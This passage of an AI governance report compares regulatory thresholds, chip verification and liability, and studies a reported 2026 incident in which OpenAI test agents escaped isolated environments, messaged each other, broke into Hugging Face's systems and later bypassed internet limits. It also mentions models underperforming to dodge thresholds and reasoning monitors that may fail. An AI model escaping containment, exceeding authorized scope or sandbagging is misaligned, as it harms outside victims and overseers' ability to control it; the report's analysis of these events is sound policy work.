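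A rule about companies also avoids some awkward definitions. Under a compute threshold, officials must decide whether a failed training run counts, and when an adjusted model becomes a new one. If a developer uses a model above the threshold to find a more efficient design, then trains a second model below the threshold with that design, officials must also decide whether the rule covers the second model. Under an entity-based law, the developer could report at regular intervals what new abilities and dangerous tendencies it had found in any of its models.

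Ball and Ramakrishnan were also wary of laws that apply only once a model shows a dangerous property. Such a law would reward companies for not looking for that property, and capability thresholds have the same problem.

Thresholds set in money go out of date slowly in most fields. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) gives the example of a US labor law that exempts businesses with under $500,000 in yearly revenue from some record-keeping. Congress set that figure in 1989, and prices are now about two and a half times what they were then, a rise of less than 3% a year. AI spending grows much faster than prices. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) cites an estimate that OpenAI spent over $5 billion on research and development in 2024, more than five times the proposed $1 billion threshold. If spending keeps rising, more companies will cross that threshold each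 year, and somebody will have to raise it.

Ball and Ramakrishnan expected to revise the figure, but less often than a compute threshold, because the companies at the frontier change more slowly than their models. That has mostly been true. Of the three companies that had built models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2023, OpenAI and Google were still among the leaders in 2026. Inflection dropped out in March 2024, when Microsoft hired most of its staff.

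Even a stable measure can have its threshold in the wrong place. In 2010 Congress required closer Federal Reserve supervision of banks with at least $50 billion in assets. It raised the threshold to $250 billion in 2018 after regional banks lobbied for relief. Silicon Valley Bank had about $209 billion in assets when it failed in March 2023, and the government guaranteed all its deposits because it considered the failure a serious danger to other banks.

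DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, four months after OpenAI's first reasoning model, and R1 roughly matched that model on many tests. DeepSeek says the final training run of V3, R1's base model, cost about $5.6 million at rental prices for chips. That is about 1/180 of the threshold in Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample law, but the $5.6 million excludes earlier research and failed experiments.

Dario Amodei, who ran the rival company Anthropic and was arguing for stricter export controls, wrote that month that DeepSeek reportedly had 50,000 advanced chips worth about $1 billion. He could not confirm the report. Even if it was right, DeepSeek would have passed the $1 billion threshold only if it had bought nearly all of the chips in one year.

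The revenue thresholds in American state laws and the EU's compute threshold would probably also have missed DeepSeek. Its V3 model uses 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which by the usual formula comes to about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the EU's threshold of 10^25. An American law would also have had little power over a Chinese company whose model anyone could download. Goemans and colleagues named open-weight models and decentralized development among the things entity-based rules handle badly.

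Ball and Ramakrishnan had a good answer to the concern that companies might split themselves up to stay under the threshold. Courts and bank regulators already know how to treat related companies as one, and any attempt would be obvious in an industry with so few leading firms. They had no equally good answer for cheap, capable models. They wrote that if dangerous abilities spread to models well behind the frontier, rules for large developers would still be necessary but might not be enough. Strict limits on who may possess a model would threaten personal liberty and might not work without close cooperation between countries, so they recommended investing heavily in protecting critical infrastructure instead.

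American officials may go further than a law with a spending threshold. According to the legal website Lawfare, the executive branch is considering a self-regulatory organization for AI, like the one that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers. Its rules would bind every frontier developer, and companies could appeal to a supervising agency and then to a federal court. The organization could change its rules without Congress, but someone would still have to decide which companies count as frontier developers.

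### Chips and data centres

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes that governments treat advanced AI chips "like we treat enriched uranium". The comparison is reasonable because, as an appendix to *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* points out, both have peaceful and harmful uses, both take huge investments to make, and the quality of each can be expressed as a number, which is the enrichment level for uranium and might be operations per watt for chips. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, adds that most of the world's AI computing power is in relatively few large data centres.

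Several proposals copy nuclear institutions closely:

- *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) would make access to the latest chips conditional on joining a scheme of regulation, much as the Non-Proliferation Treaty offers civil nuclear technology to countries that give up the bomb.
- *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) describes a quantity of compute above which a country could break an agreement, so that inspectors would have to verify how it used everything beyond that amount. The IAEA's significant quantity has a similar job.
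- *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would have chips switched off, with inspectors checking in person, wherever monitoring could not show what they were doing.

The comparison fails because the amount of compute needed for a given ability keeps falling. Barnett cites estimates that algorithmic progress cuts it by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. If a chip performs 10^15 useful operations a second, a developer could complete a training run of 10^25 FLOP in 100 days with about 1,160 chips. After one year of progress at those rates, a developer could reach the same ability in 100 days with between 19 and 390 chips.

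| Years later | Chips needed for 100 days, if efficiency improves threefold a year | If it improves sixtyfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,160 | 1,160 |
| 1 | 390 | 19 |
| 2 | 130 | 1 chip for about a month |
| 5 | 5 | 1 chip for 13 seconds |

The last figure is absurd, which suggests that nobody could sustain a sixtyfold gain for long. But a threefold gain is enough to defeat inspectors within five years, because by then only five chips would be needed, which would fit in a cupboard. Nuclear inspectors don't face this problem, because nobody has found a way to make a bomb with a few grams of plutonium.

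Inspectors could still see the largest training runs. Barnett estimates that a frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. Counting chips is therefore a good way to spot a company trying to build a new model, but a poor way to stop people from using an existing one. Copying makes existing models even harder to control. The parameters of the best open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a small portable drive, and a country could not prove to its rivals that it had deleted every copy. By contrast, inspectors can weigh plutonium, and a country that hands it over no longer has it.

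AI chips are easier to regulate than plutonium in one respect, because they go out of date. Plutonium-239 has a half-life of about 24,000 years, while better chips usually overtake an AI chip within a few years. A government that lost track of today's chips could therefore recover some control by tracking new ones from the factory. Barnett thought this considerably easier than finding chips that companies had already sold.

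*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes how developers could split up training to evade a rule that relies on detecting large clusters. By one calculation he cites, a developer could have disguised the training of BLOOM, an open language model that took about 5.8 × 10^23 FLOP, as 58 jobs of 10^22 FLOP each. Startups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters on computers spread across continents. The machines that trained one of them, INTELLECT-1, synchronized only once every 38 minutes, which makes the training hard to recognize from network traffic. These models are far behind the frontier, and Ansari's sources disagree about whether distributed training can catch up.

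Barnett's plan would restrict research into more efficient AI training so that a compute limit stays meaningful. Governments might have to track the leading researchers and interview them regularly. The United States kept bomb designs secret from 1946, but secrecy did not change the critical mass of plutonium. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which thinks frontier development should stop, so he accepts drawbacks that most governments would not.

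Any agreement would also have to work quickly. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between two rival countries. As computing power grows during the pause, a country that secretly resumes training catches up with the frozen frontier sooner, so its rival has less time to respond. The significant quantity, by contrast, has stayed the same since 1977. In one worked example, cooperation can last through month 18.9, though the precise figure depends on the model's assumptions.

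Better monitoring would take longer than that to arrive. Ansari cites an estimate that chips that count their own operations would need 18 months to four years of development, then four more years before enough of them were in use. Governments can already use cruder methods, such as measuring a data centre's electricity use or detecting its heat from above, but these cannot reliably tell AI training from a climate simulation.

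### Purposes and harms

A law can also forbid a purpose, whatever technology people use for it. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, counts any toxic chemical as a weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose, such as industry or medicine, and the type and quantity fit that purpose. The convention therefore covers poisons that nobody has invented yet. It also contains three lists of chemicals, which set out what countries must routinely declare and what inspectors check.

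The Chemical Weapons Convention's ban still covered new weapons after its lists of chemicals went out of date. In 1992 a Russian chemist, Vil Mirzayanov, revealed that Soviet laboratories had developed a new group of nerve agents, the Novichoks, which were not on the lists. In March 2018 attackers used one in the English city of Salisbury against Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer, and his daughter. The member states added Novichoks to the lists in November 2019, in the first amendment since the convention took effect 22 years earlier. Using a Novichok as a weapon already broke the convention before then, but a laboratory that made a little for research had no routine duty to declare it. Chlorine is still not listed because industry uses so much of it, but its use as a weapon in Syria also broke the convention.

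Some AI rules already work like the convention's ban, such as the EU's ban on systems that make sexual images of people without their consent. Ball and Ramakrishnan noted that identity fraud and distributing child sexual abuse material are crimes with or without AI. A ban on using any AI system to build a biological weapon would probably still make sense in 30 years.

Such a ban would be harder to check than the chemical one. The types and quantities of a chemical indicate something about its owner's purpose, since nobody needs a tonne of sarin for medicine. A general-purpose model's parameters indicate very little about purpose, because the same model can help one laboratory develop a vaccine and another make the virus, and misuse does not change its size.

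The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were taking part in an OpenAI test to measure what its models could do, so a prosecutor would have trouble finding a forbidden purpose. Ball and Ramakrishnan had foreseen this difficulty a year earlier. They argued that deception and similar faults arise during training, so rules about how customers use a model come too late, and that customers generally could not detect the faults anyway.

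Legislators can try to act earlier by requiring companies to assess each use in advance, but such a rule needs much more detail. HB 1709, a Texas bill considered in early 2025, would have required risk plans and impact assessments for AI systems whose decisions could materially affect people's access to jobs, loans or insurance. Ball and Ramakrishnan pointed out that a small firm advertising a job on social media might have to write an assessment, because the platform's algorithm decides who sees the ad. They were looking for the bill's worst consequences, and a judge might have rejected that reading. Still, legislators who require companies to foresee harms have to guess how people will use the technology, whereas a ban on a harm can be one sentence long.

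### The number of users

The AI Act already refers to how many people use a model. When the Commission designates a model below the compute threshold, it considers the model's effect on the EU market, among other factors. The Act presumes this effect to be high once 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to the model. *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Joint Research Centre, sets out how the Commission could measure this "reach".

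Under one proposal, a model's reach is the number of people who interact with it directly. People who only read an article the model wrote do not count, because then almost everyone on the internet would. Each month, a company that offers a model would report how many registered users or unique internet addresses had sent it more than a set number of requests, and how many customers had connected to it through their own software. One such customer might serve a million people, so these customers would report their own users too. The Commission would add up the figures for each model.

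Röttger and colleagues expected hundreds of companies to report, but suggested that a model's reach might matter for systemic risk only when it had millions of users. They rejected substitutes such as download counts, which do not show how many people use a model, and opinion surveys, because most people do not know which version they are using.

A threshold based on the number of users cannot go out of date the way a compute threshold does, because a million people will be as many in 2036 as they are today. It also suits the risks that concerned Röttger and colleagues, which come from models that slant political information, repeat stereotypes or mislead people about subjects such as climate change. One biased answer does little harm, but millions of them might change what a society believes. The researchers thought these risks were "almost certainly materialising right now" and that models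 do not need to be advanced to cause them.

A rule based only on how many people use a model would miss one that a single criminal uses, however good it was at designing pathogens. It would also miss models that developers test but never release, and any model before its launch, because these have almost no users. Röttger and colleagues did not count people who run a downloaded model privately, since they expected such users to be too few to affect the total. They accepted that reach alone "does not plausibly cause catastrophes" and did not recommend replacing capability tests with it.

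The count is also a weak measure because the Act regulates models, which companies replace every few months. When a company moves its customers to a new version, the old model's count falls and the new model's count starts from zero. A count for the whole service, which the Digital Services Act already uses, would be steadier.

### Liability after harm

Liability may be the oldest way of governing new technology. Someone who causes harm by failing to take reasonable care must pay for it, and courts have applied that principle to railways, medicines and software without legislators having to foresee any of them. Liability can also prevent accidents, because a company that expects to pay for harm has a reason to avoid causing it. The Hugging Face break-in is a fairly easy case for a court because the victim and the developer are known and accountants can estimate the loss.

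Ball and Ramakrishnan disagree about how liability should fit with regulation. Ball would have the federal government license private standards bodies, and would protect developers that met the standards from lawsuits over their customers' misuse. *Liability for Misuse of Models*, an online forum post, summarizes this plan. Ramakrishnan's work on negligence law puts more emphasis on using existing liability. Leicht doubts that liability is as independent of technology as it looks. Courts can handle cases in which a person used a tool, but it is harder to say who was responsible when an AI agent acts on its own.

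Liability works least well for very large harms, because a court cannot collect more than a company has. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* reports that investors had valued OpenAI at $300 billion. The economists David Cutler and Lawrence Summers estimated that Covid-19 cost the United States alone about $16 trillion. A company worth $300 billion that helped cause such a pandemic would be bankrupt after paying about 2% of the cost. The threat of a lawsuit would therefore give it no more reason to prevent a $16 trillion disaster than a $300 billion one. Damages would also not help the people who had died.

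Nuclear power companies had the same problem. A 1957 study for the US Atomic Energy Commission estimated that the worst reactor accident might cause $7 billion in property damage. Insurers would not cover a loss that large, and companies would not build reactors without cover. That year Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act, which limited total liability for an accident to $560 million, about 8% of the estimate, and committed the government to providing most of that sum. Safety depended on licences and inspections.

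### Waiting for the technology to settle

Liability appeals to people who think it is too early for detailed rules, because it can apply until those rules are written. Leicht argued that nobody knew enough about advanced AI to regulate it comprehensively. He could not say whether the law should address models, systems or companies, because the answer depended on unpredictable technical developments. In the meantime, he wanted more expertise in government, better preparation for accidents, and transparency rules.

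Leicht admitted that he did not know how to tell when the waiting should end. Chip purchases are little help, because the best chips suit almost any method, and nobody would have predicted reasoning models by watching data centres. Effects on jobs and economic growth are more reliable signs but appear late, and a new training method might suddenly raise abilities before then. He also considered laws that would take effect only when AI reached a stated level. He thought the condition would probably be too vague, or so specific that a developer could make its model underperform to avoid meeting it.

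The Collingridge dilemma is the main objection to waiting, since by the time the evidence is clear, people may depend on the technology too much to change it. Goemans and colleagues similarly argued that governments should prepare other kinds of rules before those for individual models visibly fail. However, Collingridge recommended decisions that people could easily reverse if they turned out to be wrong, and did not conclude that governments should always act early.

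Barnett's paper helps to apply that advice because it sorts the ways governments might lose control of AI by how hard they are to reverse. A country that refuses inspections can change its mind, and governments can reduce the political influence of AI companies. Finding chips after they have spread is difficult, and withdrawing a dangerous model after its release or forgetting a better algorithm is almost impossible. Barnett has a stake in early action, but the distinction does not depend on his estimate of the danger. Governments can decide later how to classify models, but they may lose the chance to record where the chips are if they wait.

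### Age, precision and early warning

| What the rule depends on | How it ages | What it gives up in precision | When it gives warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| A company's spending or revenue | Fairly well, but AI spending outgrows any fixed amount | Misses cheap or foreign developers | Before training |
| Chips and data centres | Well for the largest training runs, badly for abilities that have become cheap | Shows capacity, and shows its use only with monitoring | Before or during training |
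| A forbidden purpose or harm | Very well | Says little about accidents that nobody intended | Usually at the time of the harm |
| The number of users | Well, if officials count the service and not each model | Ignores what the model can do | After release |
| Liability | Very well | Leaves a court to decide each case, and cannot cover very large losses | After the harm, though the threat works earlier |

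The rules that stay useful longest tend to give regulators the least warning. To act before anyone is hurt, regulators have to predict harm from something they can measure beforehand, such as compute, spending or chips, but the connection between those measures and harm changes. A ban on a harm lasts because it does not depend on that connection.

Legislators can combine rules that last with rules that inspectors can check, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does. The ban in its text has lasted, while its lists give inspectors something to check, and a list that was 20 years out of date did not weaken the ban. An AI law could similarly contain a permanent ban and a general duty of care, and let officials revise the spending and chip thresholds.

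*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines frontier AI as any system no more than a year behind the best on general capability tests. This definition moves with the technology and would have covered DeepSeek in early 2025, but a developer can be sure whether its system qualifies only after testing it. The paper also raises the possibility of combining several thresholds, such as one for general ability and others for particular dangers like biology, with an outside audit required for any system that meets any one of them. Each extra threshold would bring in more companies, and the paper warns that small startups unable to manage even a light audit might decide not to launch their products.

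## Whether the lessons of a crisis outlast the systems that caused it

After something goes wrong, governments often decide which duties to make permanent. Step 5 of the argument assumes that they cannot do this for AI, partly because an accident with one generation of systems would teach little about the next. Sorting lessons by subject makes this assumption easier to test.

Some lessons are technical, such as a number, a specification or the repair of a particular flaw. Others are working practices, such as containing a dangerous system and monitoring what it does. A third group concerns institutions, meaning who must report to whom and who can order a stop. This division is the report's own, not one taken from the literature on nuclear weapons or AI.

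### The Cuban missile crisis

In October 1962 American aircraft photographed Soviet missile sites under construction in Cuba. After nearly two weeks of confrontation, Nikita Khrushchev agreed to remove the missiles. John F. Kennedy promised not to invade Cuba and privately agreed to withdraw American missiles from Turkey.

The technical part of this settlement lost most of its importance within a few years. Both sets of missiles had medium ranges, so their location mattered. But American submarines with nuclear missiles were patrolling the Mediterranean by spring 1963, and the Soviet Union later built many more missiles that could reach American cities from its own territory.

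The practice of counting missiles from above continued after the Cuban missile crisis. In 1962, Soviet crews uncovered the missiles on the decks of departing ships so that American aircraft could count them. Ten years later, SALT I relied on satellites to do the same.

The institutions lasted longest. The 1963 hotline between Washington and Moscow began as a pair of teleprinters linked by cable. Engineers moved it to satellite links in the 1970s and later added fax and email, but its purpose did not change. In 1971 the two governments also agreed to notify each other immediately of any accident that might set off a nuclear weapon of any type and risk a war.

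These arrangements lasted partly because a missile still takes about half an hour to fly between the two countries, long enough for leaders to exchange messages. If flight time had shrunk to a few seconds, the hotline would have been useless in an attack. A practice or institution can therefore go out of date when people no longer have time to use it, which is a serious possibility with AI.

### The attack on Hugging Face

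In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software. According to the company's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), AI agents in the tests got out of their isolated environments, reached the internet, and broke into Hugging Face's systems to look for solutions to their test tasks. An unreleased research model drove most of the activity. METR, which investigated independently with the nonprofit Redwood Research, reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack.

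Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, without knowing who was responsible, and reported it to law enforcement. OpenAI's security staff received an alert about unusual activity on 19 July, traced it to the attack the next day, and made the connection public on 21 July. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

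| Date in 2026 | Event | Days from the start of the break-in |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | An OpenAI agent reaches the internet without permission | 46 before |
| 11 July | Agents begin breaking into Hugging Face's systems | 0 |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack | 5 |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its part | 10 |
| 23 July | Members of Congress introduce two bills on frontier AI | 12 |
| 18 August | OpenAI announces a two-week pause in some training | 38 |
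| 26 August | OpenAI, METR and Redwood publish their findings | 46 |
| 3 September | OpenAI begins releasing GPT-6 Astra | 54 |
| 29 September | Trump and six companies sign a voluntary accord | 80 |

Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026) reported that three of Anthropic's models had broken into outside organizations during tests that staff had set up wrongly, the earliest in April. OpenAI had failed in the same way with different models, which suggests that the lesson about test environments applies to more than one system.

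### Which lessons lasted

The technical repairs quickly became inadequate. After agent activity caused an outage at OpenAI in early July, the security team closed the route the agents had found and rebuilt the affected service. On 8 July, the day OpenAI finished this work, agents found another way out, so a law requiring the July repair would have been useless. In September, after OpenAI had spent weeks strengthening the agents' isolation, an agent in a training run again got around the limits on internet access, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*.

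OpenAI's findings about working practices look more durable. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other during the attack. Agents that could not succeed tried increasingly risky methods, so the company now rewards models for stopping when a task is broken or impossible. This lesson should hold for any system trained by rewarding success.

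OpenAI had also given its internal tests weaker protection than its products. When it later repeated the test with the software and instructions that surround the public version of ChatGPT, the tendency to attack infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100. It also found that its current system for monitoring models' written reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. That result probably overstates how well the monitor works, because OpenAI had improved it using what it learned from the attack. A monitor is likely to do worse against behavior that nobody has seen before.

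Monitoring also depends on today's models writing out their reasoning in words that people can read. If developers move to models that reason in some other form, monitoring will still be good advice, but this method of doing it will no longer work. The European Commission touched on the same worry in its questions to OpenAI and Anthropic in November.

OpenAI's new rule for the most severe alerts requires staff to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The practice of stopping when in doubt could last for decades, but the 30-minute limit could be too long within a year. During the July attack, one agent gave another a six-minute deadline to act. OpenAI seems to expect this problem, since its long-term aim is for severe alerts to shut systems down with no human involved.

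The institutional failure had the least to do with AI. In late May, an OpenAI team saw agents leaving each other messages and reaching the internet, but the people who led the response to the July outage did not know how significant this was. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company had missed or failed to act on several warning signs like these. OpenAI has since written clearer rules about when staff must escalate a concern, which teams must respond, and who can stop a run or approve restarting it. A chemical plant or an airline could adopt the same rules.

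There is some evidence that the institutional lesson carried over to the next incident. In the summer, eight weeks passed between the first unauthorized internet access and OpenAI's public disclosure. In September, the company stopped the affected run and disclosed what had happened within about five days. But OpenAI may have been more alert because the scandal was recent, and one case can't show whether the habit will last.

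On 25 September, after a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel similar to the hotline for the two countries to report AI incidents to each other, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. The announcement came about 11 weeks after the attack, while the American and Soviet governments took about eight months to agree on the hotline. Such a channel does not depend on how any model works, but it is useful only if both sides use it.

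### Weeks to respond and weeks to the next model

OpenAI responded within weeks by pausing reinforcement learning (training that rewards successful behavior) on the latest models it meant to release and delaying its largest planned training run. It said it used the two-week pause to strengthen its security and test it against simulated attackers. The large run restarted on 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026). Anthropic reported in its August post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted outside cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

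On 3 September OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra to selected customers, as AFP reported in *OpenAI Begins Rollout of New Powerful AI Model GPT-6 Astra*. That was less than eight weeks after the break-in and eight days after the investigators published their findings. Astra was the first model OpenAI had rated "Critical" for its cyber abilities. The company had prepared stronger safeguards for it, which it attributed partly to the July incident and partly to Astra's capabilities.

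Later in September, OpenAI paused the remaining training, testing and use of its most capable models wherever they could operate tools. It also shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. News agencies disagreed about the reason for the pause. The Press Trust of India linked it to the agent that got around internet limits that month, while the Associated Press linked it to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer.

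The American government's main response took over 11 weeks. On 29 September Trump and the heads or senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page voluntary agreement. Business Standard's *US AI accord* lists its four layers as controls inside the company, an internal team that checks them, an outside auditor, and an independent committee of the board. The companies also agreed to make sure their models do not hack into systems in unintended ways, which is roughly what happened in July.

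All four layers are institutional lessons and would suit next year's models as well as this year's. But the accord does not appoint a common auditor or specify a testing method, and nobody can enforce it. ABP Live's *Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence’ AI Accord* quotes Trump as seeing "tremendous self-policing" and reports that the text leaves open turning parts of the accord into law. An executive order issued the same day gave officials 60 days to propose a federal definition of "super intelligence". If Congress later attaches duties to that definition, it could go out of date just as a compute threshold can.

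No binding federal rule had followed by the start of December, more than 20 weeks after the attack. In *United States*, a legal commentary from late November, Tam described several bipartisan proposals in Congress and noted that none had become law. The bill most directly tied to the attack, the AI Kill Switch Act, was still in committee on 26 November, according to Broadband Breakfast.

Not all of this activity resulted from the attack. LaCasse reports in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* that three senators were negotiating another bipartisan safety bill in September, which people familiar with the talks said was largely motivated by the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher. The European Commission based its information requests on a law that legislators finished two years before the attack. New York's RAISE Act, which takes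 effect in January 2027, reached its final form in March.

Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (5 November 2026) summarizes a draft federal bill that Anthropic circulated. Companies would have to report major safety incidents to the Commerce Department, and outside evaluators would have 72 hours to report an imminent danger. The department could ask a federal judge to halt a model only if it might soon cause over $1 billion in damage or leave more than 50 people dead or badly hurt. The July attack did far less harm than that, so officials would have had to persuade the judge that the agents might soon do much worse.

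Congress may still act. Lau and colleagues reported that Democrats had won majorities in both chambers, starting in January, and that more than two dozen House members had joined a new cross-party caucus on AI safety. The caucus plans to help write bills and to advise Congress quickly after incidents. Crowell & Moring thought that a Democratic Congress and a Republican president made the scope and timing of any law uncertain. Congress has until early March 2027 to act as quickly as the American and Soviet governments did with their hotline, so it is too soon to say that it won't follow the nuclear precedent.

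The delay so far does not support the reason in step 5. The lessons from July about internal testing, escalation and outside checks were still useful in December. Washington had not turned them into law because politicians disagreed about whether to regulate at all and whether federal rules should override state rules.

### Slowing the technology

Most proposals in this field try to make rules faster, but in the summer of 2026 many people inside the AI companies proposed working on the pace of AI development instead. On 28 July, employees of the leading companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The letter had 1,134 signatures at its launch, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to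 slow AI*.

The signatories worried that AI might soon automate AI research, and that progress could then become too fast for people to understand or control. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet, but they wanted governments to have the option of slowing development to gain time, and wrote that the world lacked the means to do so. Dean Ball, the critic of compute thresholds, had joined OpenAI by then and also signed. He did not know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary, but thought it negligent to have no plan for one.

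The blogger thezvi strongly supports the letter in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, which includes its full text and many of the replies. One reader estimated from LinkedIn staff numbers that about 10% of Anthropic's employees, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google's AI staff had signed. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the request. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute thought the letter was too soft because it referred to "emerging risks" and security measures when many researchers feared that AI could destroy civilization.

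Some lawmakers agreed that rules would not be enough. In a September letter that the New York State Assembly (2026) published, the lead lawmakers behind three state frontier AI laws called on the companies to agree immediately on a shared framework for pacing. They thought coordinated pacing was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe. Their doubts carry more weight than those of people who have only watched legislatures fail, because these lawmakers had passed laws within months.

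In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) went further than the employees' letter and argued for slowing down now, because AI had been helping to build its successors since roughly that summer and progress had accelerated sharply. The Hugging Face attack had also convinced him that a more capable swarm with the same faults could do catastrophic damage. He worried that such a swarm might be able to take over much of the internet within six to twelve months, though he did not present this as a calculation.

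Amodei's plan had three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, which Anthropic immediately committed to doing. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Amodei thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger if researchers used it to study current models, which he considered far more informative than those of 2023.

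In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed legislation based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, limits on how far AI may improve itself, and pacing. Amodei still rejected a complete pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might get ahead. He also wanted any federal law to be mainly a minimum that states could exceed, although his company's draft bill would have overridden some state laws on the same subjects.

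Slowing the technology helps a rule in the same way as reviewing the rule more often. If algorithmic efficiency improves threefold a year, a compute threshold that officials review every two years drifts by a factor of nine between reviews. If progress ran at half that speed, the drift would be a factor of three, the same as with yearly reviews at full speed. This works only if the slowdown reaches research on efficiency. If the leading companies hold back their best models while everyone else keeps finding cheaper methods, smaller developers will catch up, and more companies will have to join the agreement to slow down.

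### Objections to pacing

Trump refused to slow down AI development. The newsletter writer Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, quoted him as saying that "whoever wins AI wins". His objection was that an American slowdown would let China catch up. The Chinese newspaper Global Times called Amodei's plan an attempt to curb China's AI development. Each government suspected that the other would gain from a slowdown, and a pacing agreement that covers both would have to overcome that suspicion.

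Yet the Trump administration had already held back individual models. In the months before the employees' letter, Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 after officials found that it had similar capabilities, according to Fortune (2026). Officials used existing powers in both cases, but that does not mean those powers would be enough to hold back a whole industry for a year.

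Mark Zuckerberg suggested that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, pointing out that Meta had delayed its own Muse model over safety and security concerns (ETV Bharat, *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*, September 2026). Meta's delay and OpenAI's pause in August show that one company can hold back a model, but OpenAI's pause lasted two weeks. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), the industry's leading figures were coming to agree that a slowdown might soon be necessary but that no company could risk starting one alone. Zuckerberg did sign the accord and spoke in favor of its audits.

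Competition law is another obstacle. Rival companies that agree to limit how fast they improve their products may be breaking it, so Amodei asked the government for a waiver. According to Miller's *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (2026), Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis endorsed versions of his plan within hours. Critics saw this agreement among rivals as a warning sign. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argued that pacing would protect established companies because new ones could not afford to comply.

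Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse. But he thought the industry should not set its own pace, and noted that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Amodei's request that governments make embedded evaluators compulsory partly addresses this objection, but a waiver that let companies settle the limits among themselves would not.

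Any limit also needs somebody to check it. Amodei considered embedded evaluators the key to doing this and compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks. As Constantin described it, they would have desks, badges and company laptops, and could publish what they found. The American Conservative questioned their independence. METR claims to take no money from AI companies, but the magazine reported that part of METR's funding comes from a foundation whose co-founder now works at Anthropic. It also reported that Anthropic was paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator.

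According to thezvi's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the companies had let evaluators in by December but had not shown them everything an employee would see, largely to protect trade secrets. An evaluator who cannot see a new training method may be unable to tell how much it speeds up progress.

A speed limit would also need a measure of speed, which brings back the problem in step 4. By May 2026, METR's tests could no longer measure the strongest models, and a limit on training compute would miss gains from better algorithms. Amodei's first step avoids this by asking evaluators to judge whether a company has taken enough time to make a model safe. Evaluators can adjust that judgment as the technology changes, but companies could dispute it more easily than a number, and a foreign government would have little reason to trust it.

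Jason Wolfe of OpenAI, who signed the July letter, wanted to begin more modestly, with stronger requirements for companies to disclose their frontier training, internal use of models, and pace of progress. He argued that the public cannot decide how fast AI should develop without that information. He thought disclosure would not stop an international race, so governments would have to develop ways to verify an agreement at the same time.
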